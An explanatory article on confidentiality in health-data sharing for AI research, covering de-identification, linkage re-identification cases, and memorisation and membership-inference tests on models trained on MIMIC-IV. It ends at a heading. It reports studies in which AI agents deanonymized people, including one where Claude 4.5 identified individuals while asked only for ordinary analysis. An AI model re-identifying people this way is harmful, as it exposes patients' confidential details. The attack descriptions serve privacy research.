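# Sharing Health Data for AI Research: Confidentiality and Patient Control

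## What health data goes into AI research, and who is trusted with it?

Health data is information about a person's body, illnesses and treatment. Doctors and hospitals collect most of it to care for that person. Secondary use means using it for anything else, such as planning services, checking the safety of a drug, or research. In AI research, developers train a computer model on many patients' records so that it can, for example, find a fracture on an X-ray or estimate who is likely to have a stroke. The records contain things that patients told a doctor in confidence, and the developers usually don't know those patients.

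### One record, from consultation to publication

On 3 March 2021, Joan Pickett, an invented patient aged 67, comes to a city hospital short of breath. She tells the admitting doctor about the swelling in her legs and, after some hesitation, about how much she has been drinking since her husband died. So far only the doctor has this information.

The doctor types a note, orders a blood test and a chest X-ray, and enters diagnosis codes for heart failure and alcohol dependence. All of this goes into the hospital's database. Under European and British law, the hospital is the data controller, which means it decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. Nurses, pharmacists and billing clerks whom Joan never meets can open parts of her record.

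Some years later a research team asks for the records of patients like her, and hospital staff prepare a research extract. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff did this at one Boston hospital. They listed the eligible patients, kept only the database rows about them, removed names and other identifiers, and replaced record numbers with random ones. For each patient, they also picked a random number of days and moved every date in the record forward by that number. Joan's admission might then fall on 14 August 2158 and her discharge on 20 August, still six days apart, which is what a researcher needs to know. The hospital keeps the original. The research team either receives a copy or works inside a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers analyse records without downloading them.

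The researchers then turn the extract into a training set. Suppose they are building a health record model, a large AI model that learns from many medical histories to predict what comes next in one. They write each patient's history as a string of short symbols in chronological order: admission, heart failure, blood result, drug, discharge. Joan's history is one string among hundreds of thousands. The team holds the training set, often on a cloud company's computers.

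Training produces the model, a file of numbers. The university or company that trained it holds it at first and may later sell it, publish it or install it in other hospitals. Finally, a journal publishes the results for anyone to read, perhaps in a table of patient counts and a measure of accuracy, which should contain nothing about Joan in particular.

### Codes, notes, scans and genomes

Coded records are the easiest for a computer to use, because hospitals that follow the same coding system record heart failure the same way, but they leave out a great deal. UK Biobank, a research database, illustrates this with an imaginary participant who tells her family doctor that she feels restless, cannot concentrate and has been arguing with colleagues. The doctor writes this down as free text and saves a code for "stress at work". Researchers get the code but not the note. A filter also removes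 codes on subjects such as sexual orientation and codes for conditions rare enough to identify one person.

Free-text notes contain details that the codes omit, including the doctor's reasoning and the patient's circumstances. These details make the notes valuable for AI, but the notes are difficult to share because a name or an employer can appear in any sentence.

Hospitals keep scans in a separate image archive, according to Lutz de Araujo, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Medical Imaging Data Calls for a Thoughtful and Collaborative Approach*. Several of these researchers have a stake in Segmed, an imaging-data company. Each file carries text about the patient and the machine. Sometimes the patient's details also appear in the image itself, and software has to find them and cover them with black boxes.

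Genetic data is the largest type of health data per person. According to UK Biobank's *Genetic data* page, the project measured about 850,000 genetic variants directly in each participant and statistically inferred more than 90 million others. People can change their address after a leak but not their genome, which also partly describes their relatives.

### MIMIC-IV and UK Biobank

Much of the evidence on confidentiality in medical AI comes from two datasets, which include people's data on quite different terms.

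The MIMIC-IV dataset covers 364,627 patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays. It includes laboratory results, prescriptions, fluids given and billing codes, and researchers can link it to companion sets of clinical notes and chest X-rays. The hospital's ethics board waived the requirement for individual patient consent. To get access, researchers must obtain credentials, complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Anyone can view the *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo* (2023), which has 100 patients and no free-text notes.

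UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers, mostly middle-aged, between 2006 and 2010. They agreed to let the project follow their health through their medical records. It now holds whole genome sequences for all 500,000 and scans of 100,000, along with questionnaires, blood measurements and hospital records. Staff remove identifying information before approved researchers from around the world work on the data through an online platform.

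For years UK Biobank had no central route to its English participants' GP records. Ali (2026) points out in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each GP practice is the data controller for its own patients, so thousands of practices had a say. In February 2026 the government published a notice that lets NHS England, the body that runs the health service there, pass on the coded part of those records. Responsibility for providing the data moved from the practices to NHS England, so participants were now trusting a different institution with that role. UK Biobank told them that the consent they gave on joining already covered this, and they did not have to sign anything new.

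### Why so many records, and why real ones

Rare events are part of the reason. A disease that develops in fewer than 1.5% of people over two years produces fewer than 75 cases among 5,000 patients. That leaves little to learn from once a researcher divides the cases by age, sex and other illnesses.

The other reason is that health record models seem to improve with size, much as chatbots did. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Comet on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, had pooled the records from 310 health systems. Comet generates many possible futures from a patient's history and estimates the risk of a stroke, for example, as the share of those futures that include one. The largest version matched or beat single-purpose models on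 most of 78 tasks, though it fell short on the complications of high cholesterol.

That result is a weaker argument for collecting everybody's records than it may appear. The team enlarged the models and lengthened their training together, so the comparison does not show what an extra million patients would add. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, did vary the amount of data when they built Delphi-2M, a model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases from UK Biobank records, and found that more data gave better predictions. But a single blood marker predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did. The variety of the data matters too. UK Biobank's volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and Delphi-2M reproduced quirks in how their data had reached the project. It predicted a rate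 of septicaemia (blood poisoning) eight times higher for people with other hospital data than for those without, partly, it seems, because hospital records were missing for some participants. More records of the same kind would probably not fix this problem.

Developers need health records both to train a model and to evaluate it. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers until its predictions fit the histories in the records. In evaluation, researchers keep those numbers fixed, run the model on people whose records were not used in training, and compare its predictions with what happened to them. Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank participants and used those of another 100,639 to check it and tune its design. They then tested it, unchanged, on the records of 1.93 million Danes. They measured the chance that the model ranks someone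 who gets a disease above someone who does not, where guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.69 on later UK Biobank records and 0.67 on the Danish records.

The Danish figure had to come from real patients because the aim was to learn whether the model works on people unlike those it was trained on. Training and evaluation both give whoever runs the software access to patient records, but evaluation does not change the model, so the model cannot retain those patients' details.

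### Confidentiality, privacy and data protection

Confidentiality is the duty of someone who receives information in trust, such as a doctor, not to share it outside the terms on which it was given. This duty arises from a relationship, whereas privacy is wider and concerns what anyone may find out about a person. A stranger who photographs Joan through her bedroom window invades her privacy but doesn't breach confidentiality, because she never confided in him. Data protection is a body of law on handling personal data, and it covers matters that have little to do with secrecy. For example, a hospital that records the wrong blood group for Joan may break data-protection law even if it discloses nothing about her.

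Doctors have recognised the duty of confidentiality since the time of Hippocrates, and the usual defence of it is practical. Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues argue in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* (2025) that patients who suspect their information will travel beyond their care are likely to hold back relevant details, which leads to worse diagnosis and treatment. Had Joan kept quiet about her drinking, the doctor might have missed a cause of her heart failure. Their paper is a review of ethical writing, so it does not measure how many patients hold back, or whether research on records with the names removed puts them off in the same way as gossip would. They also identify two new pressures that AI brings. Outside companies want access to records to build and test their systems, and doctors may be tempted to order tests that are more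 useful to a developer than to the patient.

None of this settles whether the hospital wronged Joan by giving her record to researchers. One influential approach is contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the information was given, so even very sensitive information can be shared properly. *Position* (2025), a paper on how AI researchers apply the theory, gives the example of a patient who tells an emergency crew about an illness.

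*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists five things a privacy norm specifies: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. In the consultation, Joan tells a doctor about her drinking, in confidence, for her treatment. When the hospital passes the same information to a software company to develop a product, the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed. Under this theory, whether the new flow is acceptable depends on whether the norms of medicine allow it, regardless of how the data is labeled.

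There may be no settled answer. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* accepts that some flows have no norm to govern them, and the training of commercial models on hospital records may well be one. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) raises two further objections. Because the theory relies on established norms, it offers little basis for criticizing a bad practice that everyone has got used to. It also handles inference poorly. If a model infers from Joan's blood results that she drinks, she never sent that fact to anyone, so it is hard to say which flow went wrong.

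### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous

Hospitals usually answer such worries by saying that the names have gone. How much comfort that gives depends on what remains. This is part of Joan's record, with each of the three forms that researchers might see:

| Form | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Original record | Joan Pickett, born 12 May 1953, hospital number 4471902. Admitted 3 March 2021, discharged 9 March. Heart failure, alcohol dependence. |
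| De-identified | Woman, 67, in hospital for six days in 2021. Heart failure, alcohol dependence. |
| Pseudonymised | Patient 10382: woman, 67, in hospital for six days in 2021. Heart failure, alcohol dependence. (The hospital keeps a key showing that 10382 is Joan Pickett.) |
| Anonymous | Between 2018 and 2022 the hospital admitted 1,240 women over 60 with heart failure. |

De-identified data no longer contains names or other direct identifiers, but someone may still be able to tell whose it is. Pseudonymised data is de-identified data with a code in place of the name, so that whoever has the key can link it back to the patient, for instance to add next year's results. Data is anonymous only if nobody likely to try could reasonably link it to a person. In the table, Joan's record becomes anonymous when it is merged into a count, but a count is of little use for training a model that needs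 whole histories.

Terms such as "de-identified" and "pseudonymised" also carry different legal weight in the United States and Europe. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) traces "de-identification" to HIPAA, the American health privacy law. One way to meet HIPAA's standard is to remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs and every date more exact than a year. *Assessing the Evolution and Influence of Medical Open Databases on Biomedical Research* (Yang, Pan and colleagues) lists all 18. Once data is de-identified, HIPAA no longer applies. European law still treats pseudonymised data as personal data and stops applying only when the data is anonymous. A hospital can therefore truthfully describe a dataset as de-identified when a European regulator would still consider it personal data.

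### Where confidentiality can fail

Confidentiality can fail in the dataset itself. A neighbour who knows that Joan spent six days in hospital in 2021 might pick out her row and learn about her drinking. Hallaj and colleagues call details such as sex, location, dates and diagnosis codes quasi-identifiers, which are harmless alone but can identify someone when combined with outside information.

Confidentiality can fail through memorisation, in which a trained model retains details of particular training records as well as the general patterns in them. Because of this risk, the MIMIC-IV team asks anyone who builds a model from its data to treat the model as sensitive and share it only under the same agreement as the records.

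Confidentiality can also fail because of whoever does the analysis. Approved researchers may expose the records they are allowed to see, sometimes by accident. In March 2026, UK Biobank responded to press claims about researchers who had unintentionally put de-identified participant data in online repositories while sharing their computer code. Its response was a notice on its page *The world’s most comprehensive biomedical dataset*. The analyst may also be an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, for example by writing and running its own database queries. An agent with access to Joan's record can send it somewhere that nobody intended.

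## Can patients be recognised once their names are removed?

Some patients can be recognised by anyone who already knows a little about them. Suppose Joan Pickett's neighbour gets hold of the hospital's de-identified extract. He knows that she is a woman, that she was 67, and that she spent six days in hospital in 2021, so he searches for rows that match. If forty rows match, he learns little, but if only one does, he can read her diagnosis of alcohol dependence, which he hadn't known about. Computer scientists call this a linkage attack, because it links an unnamed record to outside information about a named person.

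### Hiding in a group

A neighbour who knows a few facts about a patient cannot pick out that patient's record if enough other patients share those facts. In *k-anonymity* (2002), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney turned this into a test that a hospital can apply before it releases data. A dataset is k-anonymous if, on the facts an outsider might know, each person's record looks the same as those of at least k − 1 other people. If k is 5, the neighbour cannot use those facts to narrow the search to fewer than five records.

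A few facts can be enough to identify a patient whose name has been removed. In a town of 60,000 people spread evenly over 80 birth years and two sexes, 375 people share each combination of birth year and sex. If a woman there has a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, the chance that none of the other 374 women born in her year has it is 0.999^374, or about 69%. If the whole town is in the data, someone who knows her birth year, sex and diagnosis will probably find exactly one matching record.

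The hospital can fix this by making the data vaguer. If it gives ages in 20-year bands, 7,500 people share each combination and about 7.5 of them have the disease. But a researcher can no longer tell a 50-year-old patient from a 69-year-old. Each further fact in the record also makes the groups smaller again, and a medical history may contain hundreds of facts.

Data can also pass this test and still reveal something private about a patient. If all five women who match Joan's description are dependent on alcohol, the neighbour learns that she is too, without working out which row is hers.

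### From voter rolls to medical bills

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that insured state employees gave researchers hospital data with the names removed, and Governor William Weld assured the public that this protected patients. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived. By her account, six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code (the American postal code). The hospital data also included birth date, sex and ZIP code, so she could identify Weld's record by matching it to the voter list, a method known as a linkage attack. She also estimated from census figures that up to 87% of Americans had a unique combination of the three.

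In a paper summarised by IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University later objected that the argument for the record being Weld's relied on "the myth of the perfect population register". A voter list leaves out everyone who hasn't registered, and one of those people might have been the patient. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) calculated a 58% chance that Weld was the only person with those details and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right record. The second figure is higher because someone choosing between two matching people is still right half the time. If the hospital data had also shown that the patient had five children, Sweeney's chance of being right would have been 99.8%.

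A later study by Sweeney, *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), used a file of nearly all the state's hospital stays, which Washington was selling for $50. Sweeney collected newspaper stories from 2011 about people taken to hospital, mostly after car crashes and assaults, and looked for them among that year's 648,384 stays. Of 81 people, 35 (43%) matched exactly one record, and a reporter contacted patients to verify the matches. A crash victim's record might also list a drug problem that the newspaper had not reported. The file gave full ZIP codes and ages in months, which HIPAA's list of details to remove would not have allowed, but state collections are exempt from that law. The match rate would therefore probably be lower for data that follows the list.

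In August 2016, Australia's federal health department put 30 years of medical and prescription bills for 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people, online for anyone to download. Staff had encrypted the identity numbers, removed some rare events and moved dates by up to two weeks. In September, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague broke the encryption of the doctors' numbers, and the department then took the data down. They later showed, in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), that they could identify patients without breaking any encryption.

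Teague first searched the data for herself. It included 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Adding the years in which two of her children were born narrowed these to 59, and adding her home state narrowed them to 23. When she used the children's exact birth dates, allowing for the two-week shift, no one matched. She was not in the sample, but if she had been, a few facts of the kind found in a short online biography would have identified her.

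The team then made 43 searches for mothers, footballers and politicians whose medical events had been in the news. Seven searches returned a single record, and the team judged that three or four of those records belonged to the right person. They also thought they had found a senator who once had tuberculosis, until national figures showed that three other men of about the same age in the same state had taken the test at around that time. Australia's privacy regulator nevertheless decided that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable", according to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), a later paper by the same team.

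### From unique to identified

The regulator and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as identifying a patient. A record is unique if no other record has the same combination of facts. A patient is identified only when someone who knows those facts about a named person correctly matches them to the record. Far more patients can be unique than are identified. In the Australian data, more than 55,000 women were unique by their year of birth and the dates they gave birth, but the team named only a handful of people.

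Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, an often-quoted figure that their summary extends to all Americans. Their statistical model learns from a small sample how common each characteristic is and which ones go together, then estimates p, the chance that a random person has a particular combination. In a population of n people, someone with that combination is unique with probability (1 − p) to the power n − 1, the same calculation as for the woman in the imaginary town. They tested the model on 210 populations for which they had the full data. When it rated people as more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about one time in 15.

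If a record in a partial dataset matches a person on 15 facts, it almost certainly belongs to that person. This counters a common defence of data sharing, that the match could always be somebody else. But the attacker has to know all 15 facts correctly, and a neighbour seldom does.

Other organisations, such as health insurers, know much more than a neighbour because they have their customers' bills, with names attached. Culnane and colleagues added up what the government had paid for each of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, and found that nearly 900,000 had a total that no other patient shared. An insurer could match those totals to its own files without knowing anything else about the patients, and probably nobody would find out. Making the dates less precise helps only gradually. Even with shifts of up to 90 days, which would ruin many studies of pregnancy, more than 9,000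 mothers were still unique.

Some medical measurements are unique to a patient, but a neighbour or insurer cannot yet use them to find out who the patient is. Hallaj and colleagues review studies in which software recognised the same person from two samples of their data. Accuracy was 95% to 99% for images of the retina, 75% to 100% for heart traces and up to 86% for glucose monitors. Hallaj and colleagues call this "pseudo-reidentification" because the software can match two heart traces to one person but cannot identify that person. Doing so would require a heart trace already linked to the person's name, and few people have put one online.

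### What language models change

Until recently, tracing a record back to a person took skill and patience. Language models have made it easier, especially with free text.

The first difficulty with free text is removing the names. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which a name-detector trained on a different collection of notes found only 39% of the names, while older tools that look words up in a dictionary found 97%. Hospitals also can't always tell how well their own software works. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a language model with instructions tailored to one institution found identifiers missed by both the software and the reference answers used to grade it. Published accuracy scores may therefore be too high.

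In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used standard software to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They then trained a language model to guess six things from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a rich or a poor area, and the year and month of the note. A simulated attacker used these guesses to filter a database of patients, then picked someone at random from those who fit. At best, the attacker found the right person 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts, compared with 0.0091% when always guessing the most common answers.

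That is a 37-fold increase on a very small number. The attacker would be wrong 299 times out of 300 and would not know which guess was correct. The simulation also assumes the attacker has a complete list of the patients, which few outsiders have. On the other hand, the model was BERT, a small model from 2018, and a real attacker would look for more clues instead of picking at random.

Jiang and colleagues measured how well a model could predict a patient's borough, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.83 from the original note, 0.78 from the whole de-identified note and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone. Most of the predictive information in the de-identified note therefore seems to have come from non-medical details, such as a hobby. Jiang and colleagues see a paradox, because the medical content that makes a note useful also reveals whose it is, but their figures support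 a weaker claim. A hospital could remove the non-medical details, but the usual software removes only names, dates and similar identifiers.

Researchers have tested much stronger systems on people who were not patients. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. AI agents were given two of a person's ratings, slightly altered, and asked to find that person among 1,000 users. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and one running on Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a method that specialists designed for this task in 2008. With eight ratings, both agents and the 2008 method succeeded at least 97% of the time.

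Ko and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the case of medical notes, because it used untidy text and had no list of candidates. They chose 40 search histories from a set released by the internet company AOL in 2006, leaving out any in which people had searched for their own names. An agent with web access made 10 identifications that the team could confirm. In a further set of 20 constructed cases, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16, although it had been told to do an ordinary analysis, with no mention of identifying anyone.

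Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew. They gave an AI agent summaries of the users' posts, with names and links removed, and had it search the web to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. These users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than most. The team also tested the agent on 33 scientists from a set of partly redacted interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published. They believe it identified nine, but could not fully verify those matches.

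Each attempt on a profile cost between $1 and $4, so someone could try 10,000 people for $10,000 to $40,000, while a human investigator might need hours for each. The success rate would probably be lower for patients than for scientists, whose papers are online under their names, because most hospital stays leave no public trace. The patients most exposed are those whose illness made the news or who have written about it online. The actual rate for patients is unknown, because none of these experiments gave a current agent both real hospital notes and access to the open web, and data agreements often forbid sending notes to an outside AI service.

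### Faces and genomes

With head scans and genomes, there is no separate identifier to delete, because the medical data is itself the identifier.

A brain scan is a stack of images that usually includes the skin. Software can trace where the skin meets the air in each image and build a three-dimensional model of the face, which someone can compare with photographs. Retinas are just as distinctive, but a face is easier to identify because billions of people have named pictures of their faces online, and hardly anyone has one of their retina. The usual remedy is "defacing", in which software blurs or removes the face and leaves the brain. This may destroy what researchers need to see if they study the jaw, the eyes or the sinuses.

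Chest X-rays lie somewhere in between. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, describe a model that could tell whether two X-rays came from the same patient, even when years had passed and new disease had appeared. They point out that a match doesn't identify the patient unless one of the X-rays comes with a name or other private details. Such details can be left in by accident. Google cancelled the release of a large set of chest X-rays after finding patients' details still in some of the images.

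A genome can never be k-anonymous for any k above 1, identical twins aside. Removing detail doesn't help much, because a small fraction of a person's genetic variants is enough to single them out. Whether anyone can identify that person depends, as with faces, on what they can compare the genome with. UK Biobank rates this risk as "relatively small" in its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), because a researcher would need a second genetic sequence already labelled with the participant's name. But the same report advises participants to be careful about joining other large genetic databases, which are where such a sequence would come from. Even if participants are careful, a cousin who uploads a profile to a family-history website may help an attacker identify them, because relatives share long stretches of DNA.

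### The case for sharing anyway

Seastedt and colleagues accept that perfect anonymity is impossible but argue that health data should still be shared more widely. They searched the medical literature for reports of patients being re-identified from openly shared health data, and found very few in the 65 papers they read. They also searched more than 10,000 American news outlets from September 2016 to September 2021. Of 186 stories about re-identification, 23 concerned an actual case, and none of those involved health data. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* adds that nobody is known to have re-identified a patient in the MIMIC datasets since the first release in 1996.

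They suggest that criminals have better targets than de-identified records, which are worth less and take more work to exploit. Hospital servers hold names, addresses and insurance numbers, and hacking was the most common cause of the American health data breaches they examined. Restrictions on sharing also harm people. If sharing becomes harder, rich countries will still manage it but poor ones may not, and developers will go on building medical AI from the records of the same few populations.

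The search left out genomic studies and news from outside the United States. The second exclusion removed the Australian case, which fell within those five years and is one of the best-documented re-identifications of health data. Other cases may also have gone unreported. When Sweeney looked for complaints about state hospital files in 2013, she found none, but most patients didn't know that the files existed, and it was unclear where they could have complained. An employer who looks up a job applicant also has good reason not to reveal it. One of the co-authors, Leo Anthony Celi, helped to create MIMIC-IV, so he is hardly a neutral judge of the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

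The newer attacks weaken the premise that re-identification takes a lot of effort, which had reassured Seastedt and colleagues. Lermen and colleagues have shown that it now costs a few dollars for some kinds of text. A good safety record from the years when the work was slow and required skill is therefore a poor guide to the future. The other premise, that an attacker needs named information matching the record, has held up better, because AI agents can find such information but can't create it.

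Seastedt and colleagues admit that they have no data directly showing that tighter rules would shut poorer countries out. Neither the risk of patients being recognised nor the harm done by restrictions has been reliably measured, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that one outweighs the other.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. MIMIC, the dataset that Seastedt and colleagues present as a model, requires users to sign an agreement. Culnane and colleagues, who oppose putting detailed patient records on the open web, list licensed access with penalties for misuse among the alternatives. However, Seastedt and colleagues want heavy penalties for anyone who re-identifies patients. When the Australian government proposed such a law in 2016, Culnane and colleagues objected that it would deter the researchers who expose weak protection but do little about an insurer that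 matches records in private. An exemption for good-faith security research would meet much of that objection.

### UK Biobank's own assessment

After sellers offered its participants' de-identified data on a Chinese shopping website in April 2026, UK Biobank had to re-examine whether participants could be identified. Its oversight committee reported in June. As far as UK Biobank knows, nobody has identified a participant without that person's cooperation. But a former partner or an employer may already know much of what a cooperative participant would reveal, and might be able to identify that person without their help.

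The committee's report describes what staff do to keep participants from being recognised. They withhold the name of the hospital that admitted a participant, any date that would reveal an exact birthday, unedited free text and rare occupations. By default, researchers get brain scans only with the facial features removed. Staff give a participant's location only on request, either as a one-kilometre square or as a small statistical area. No project gets both, since a researcher who overlaid the two could sometimes narrow down where a person lives. In thinly populated places, the square is ten kilometres across.

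These measures are sensible and go further than removing names, but they don't justify the statement in the chair's covering letter that the data contains no "indirectly identifiable information". Elsewhere in the report, the committee calls for a forensic statistical analysis of the risk that takes account of rare diseases, remote postcodes, participants' social media posts and the latest AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos. That analysis would have little purpose if nothing in the data could help identify a person.

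The committee also complains of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on re-identification, and of the many ways researchers measure it. The complaint is fair, because the published figures measure different things. Sweeney's 87% is the share of Americans with a unique combination of three facts, her 43% is the share of people in news stories whose records she found, and Jiang and colleagues' 0.34% is the success rate of a guess. None of these is the chance that someone will identify a particular UK Biobank participant, which also depends on who gets the data and how hard they try. UK Biobank plans to commission outside research on this with other projects that hold patient data. It has also asked for a faster review of the risk that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

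## Can a trained model reveal the records it learned from?

A trained model can reveal parts of the records it learned from, but how much depends on the type of model and how it was trained. Researchers have prompted language models to reproduce names and dates from hospital notes. In health record models, which work on coded histories, they have so far found only faint traces of individual patients. Both findings are easy to misread, because a model can make a correct prediction about a patient without having retained anything about them.

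### Knowledge or memory

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) built an electronic health record (EHR) model from MIMIC-IV. Software turns each patient's history into a string of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list of 4,509. A diagnosis becomes one or more tokens. A blood result becomes a token showing which tenth of all results it falls into, from lowest to highest. The software replaces dates with tokens for the time between events. Half of the histories are shorter than about 340 tokens, but the longest has more than 220,000.

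In training, the model receives the beginning of a history and gives each of the 4,509 tokens a probability of coming next. A program checks which token came next and adjusts the model's numbers to make that token a little more probable. To predict a patient's future, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats.

Suppose Joan Pickett's history is in the training data, and someone later enters the beginning of it, which describes a woman of 67 with heart failure and abnormal liver tests. The model gives alcohol dependence a probability of 30%. Perhaps three in ten of the patients with such a history were dependent on alcohol, or perhaps training adjusted the model's numbers to fit Joan's own record. Training adjusts them the same way in both cases, so the output looks the same.

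Training a second model on the same records without Joan's would show whether the first model's 30% depended on her record. If the second model also gives 30%, the first model's figure did not depend on her record. If it gives 5%, the other 25 points came from her record. Doing this for every patient would take far too much computation, so researchers usually compare the model's performance on patients in the training data with its performance on held-out patients, whose records they kept out of training. If the model performs better on the training patients, that is evidence of memorisation, the retention of details from particular records.

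*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) applies a seemingly stricter definition from chatbot research to health records. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given the preceding text and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduces it exactly. For coded records, this definition can count too many passages as extractable, because a run of normal blood results is easy to predict without having seen the patient's record.

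In membership inference, an attacker tries to use a model to tell whether a given person's record was in its training data. In attribute disclosure, an attacker who already knows some facts about a person gets the model to reveal a sensitive fact they don't know, as when someone who knows about Joan's heart failure learns about her drinking.

What membership in a training set reveals about a person depends on the dataset. For MIMIC-IV, it would show only that someone had been to one Boston hospital. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so membership reveals the diagnosis. Membership inference also serves as a general measure of leakage. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability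 Without Reference Models* (2025), its success rate puts a limit on how well other attacks can do.

### Six tests on a model trained on MIMIC-IV

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) designed six tests for the case where an outsider can prompt a model and see its output but cannot look inside it. They ran the tests on EHRMamba2, a health record model trained on MIMIC-IV.

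In their first test, they entered the beginnings of 3,000 training patients' records and compared the next 100 codes the model generated with the real ones. The match was closer when they entered more of a patient's history. But the best matches were short records full of routine laboratory tests with normal results, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them. The model also generated rare codes less often than they occur in the data.

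The second test therefore looked only at diagnoses that carry a stigma: infections such as HIV, substance abuse, and mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. The team deleted codes directly related to the condition from each prompt and had the model generate many continuations. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them. These are the results for mental illness:

| What the prompt contained | Patients flagged | Flags that were correct | Affected patients whom the flags found |
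|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | – | 0% |
| First 10 codes of the record | 8 | 89% | 0.4% |
| First 20 codes | 11 | 73% | 0.7% |
| First 50 codes | 202 | 72% | 11% |

Age is the only demographic fact this model uses, and age alone revealed no sensitive diagnoses. With 50 codes, 72% of the flags for mental illness were correct, although only 6% of the patients had such a diagnosis. This looks like a leak because it is twelve times better than picking patients at random.

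But a psychiatrist who read the same 50 codes might do just as well. The codes can include drugs or patterns of emergency visits that are common among people with bipolar disorder. In one of the HIV cases, the prompt contained a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, which would have led a doctor to suspect HIV too. The 72% is the precision, or the share of flags that are correct, and does not show why they are correct. The flags would show memorisation only if they were correct more often for training patients than for held-out ones, and Tonekaboni and colleagues did not make that comparison in this test. The model also missed 89% of the patients with a mental illness, which would be surprising if it had memorised all its patients' records.

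Earlier work on simpler models had similar results. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found that attackers who see only a model's outputs rarely learn anything they could not have worked out without the model. Attackers who could examine the model's internal numbers reliably picked out some records that they would otherwise have missed.

If Joan's employer uses a model to infer that she drinks, the harm to her may be the same whether the model memorized her record or made a prediction from other people's records. But leaving her record out of the training data would prevent only the memorization.

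One patient in the second test shows how hard the two are to separate. The prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who arrived at the emergency department and was soon discharged. It contained little else, yet alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a failure because they see nothing in the prompt that points to alcohol. That is debatable, since drinking is a common cause of falls in middle age and many doctors would ask this patient about it. But only about 7% of the patients had any diagnosis of substance abuse, so 31% is a big jump from so little information. It would help to know how often the model generates alcohol abuse for other 48-year-olds who fall, including some it was never trained on.

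The team put such cases through another test, in which they changed only the patient's age. If the diagnosis disappears after a small change, they conclude that the model had tied it to one person. In an alcohol case that they present in detail, the probability stayed much the same at nearby ages and fell for older people, which suggests a general pattern. They also tried the test on a toy model with a built-in "memory" that made any sequence starting with the digits 0 and 1 produce a 9. Changing the first digit cut the share of sequences with a 9 from 100% to about 2.5%, so the test worked. But the team had built the memory to depend on the digit they changed. A real model might tie a diagnosis to a patient through other codes in the record, and then changing the age would make no difference.

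The remaining tests found little leakage. The team tried to infer sensitive diagnoses from the list of numbers the model uses to summarize each patient's history, and did barely better than guessing. They also tested whether they could tell which of 10,000 records had been used in training. Patients in the training data scored slightly higher than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Finally, the team tested patients who are easy to single out. The model produced no flags for patients over 85. When the team entered codes that occur only once in the data, two gave worrying results, but these were the codes for sedative dependence and a manic episode, so an attacker who knew enough to enter them would already have known the sensitive diagnosis.

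### Labels that no doctor could guess

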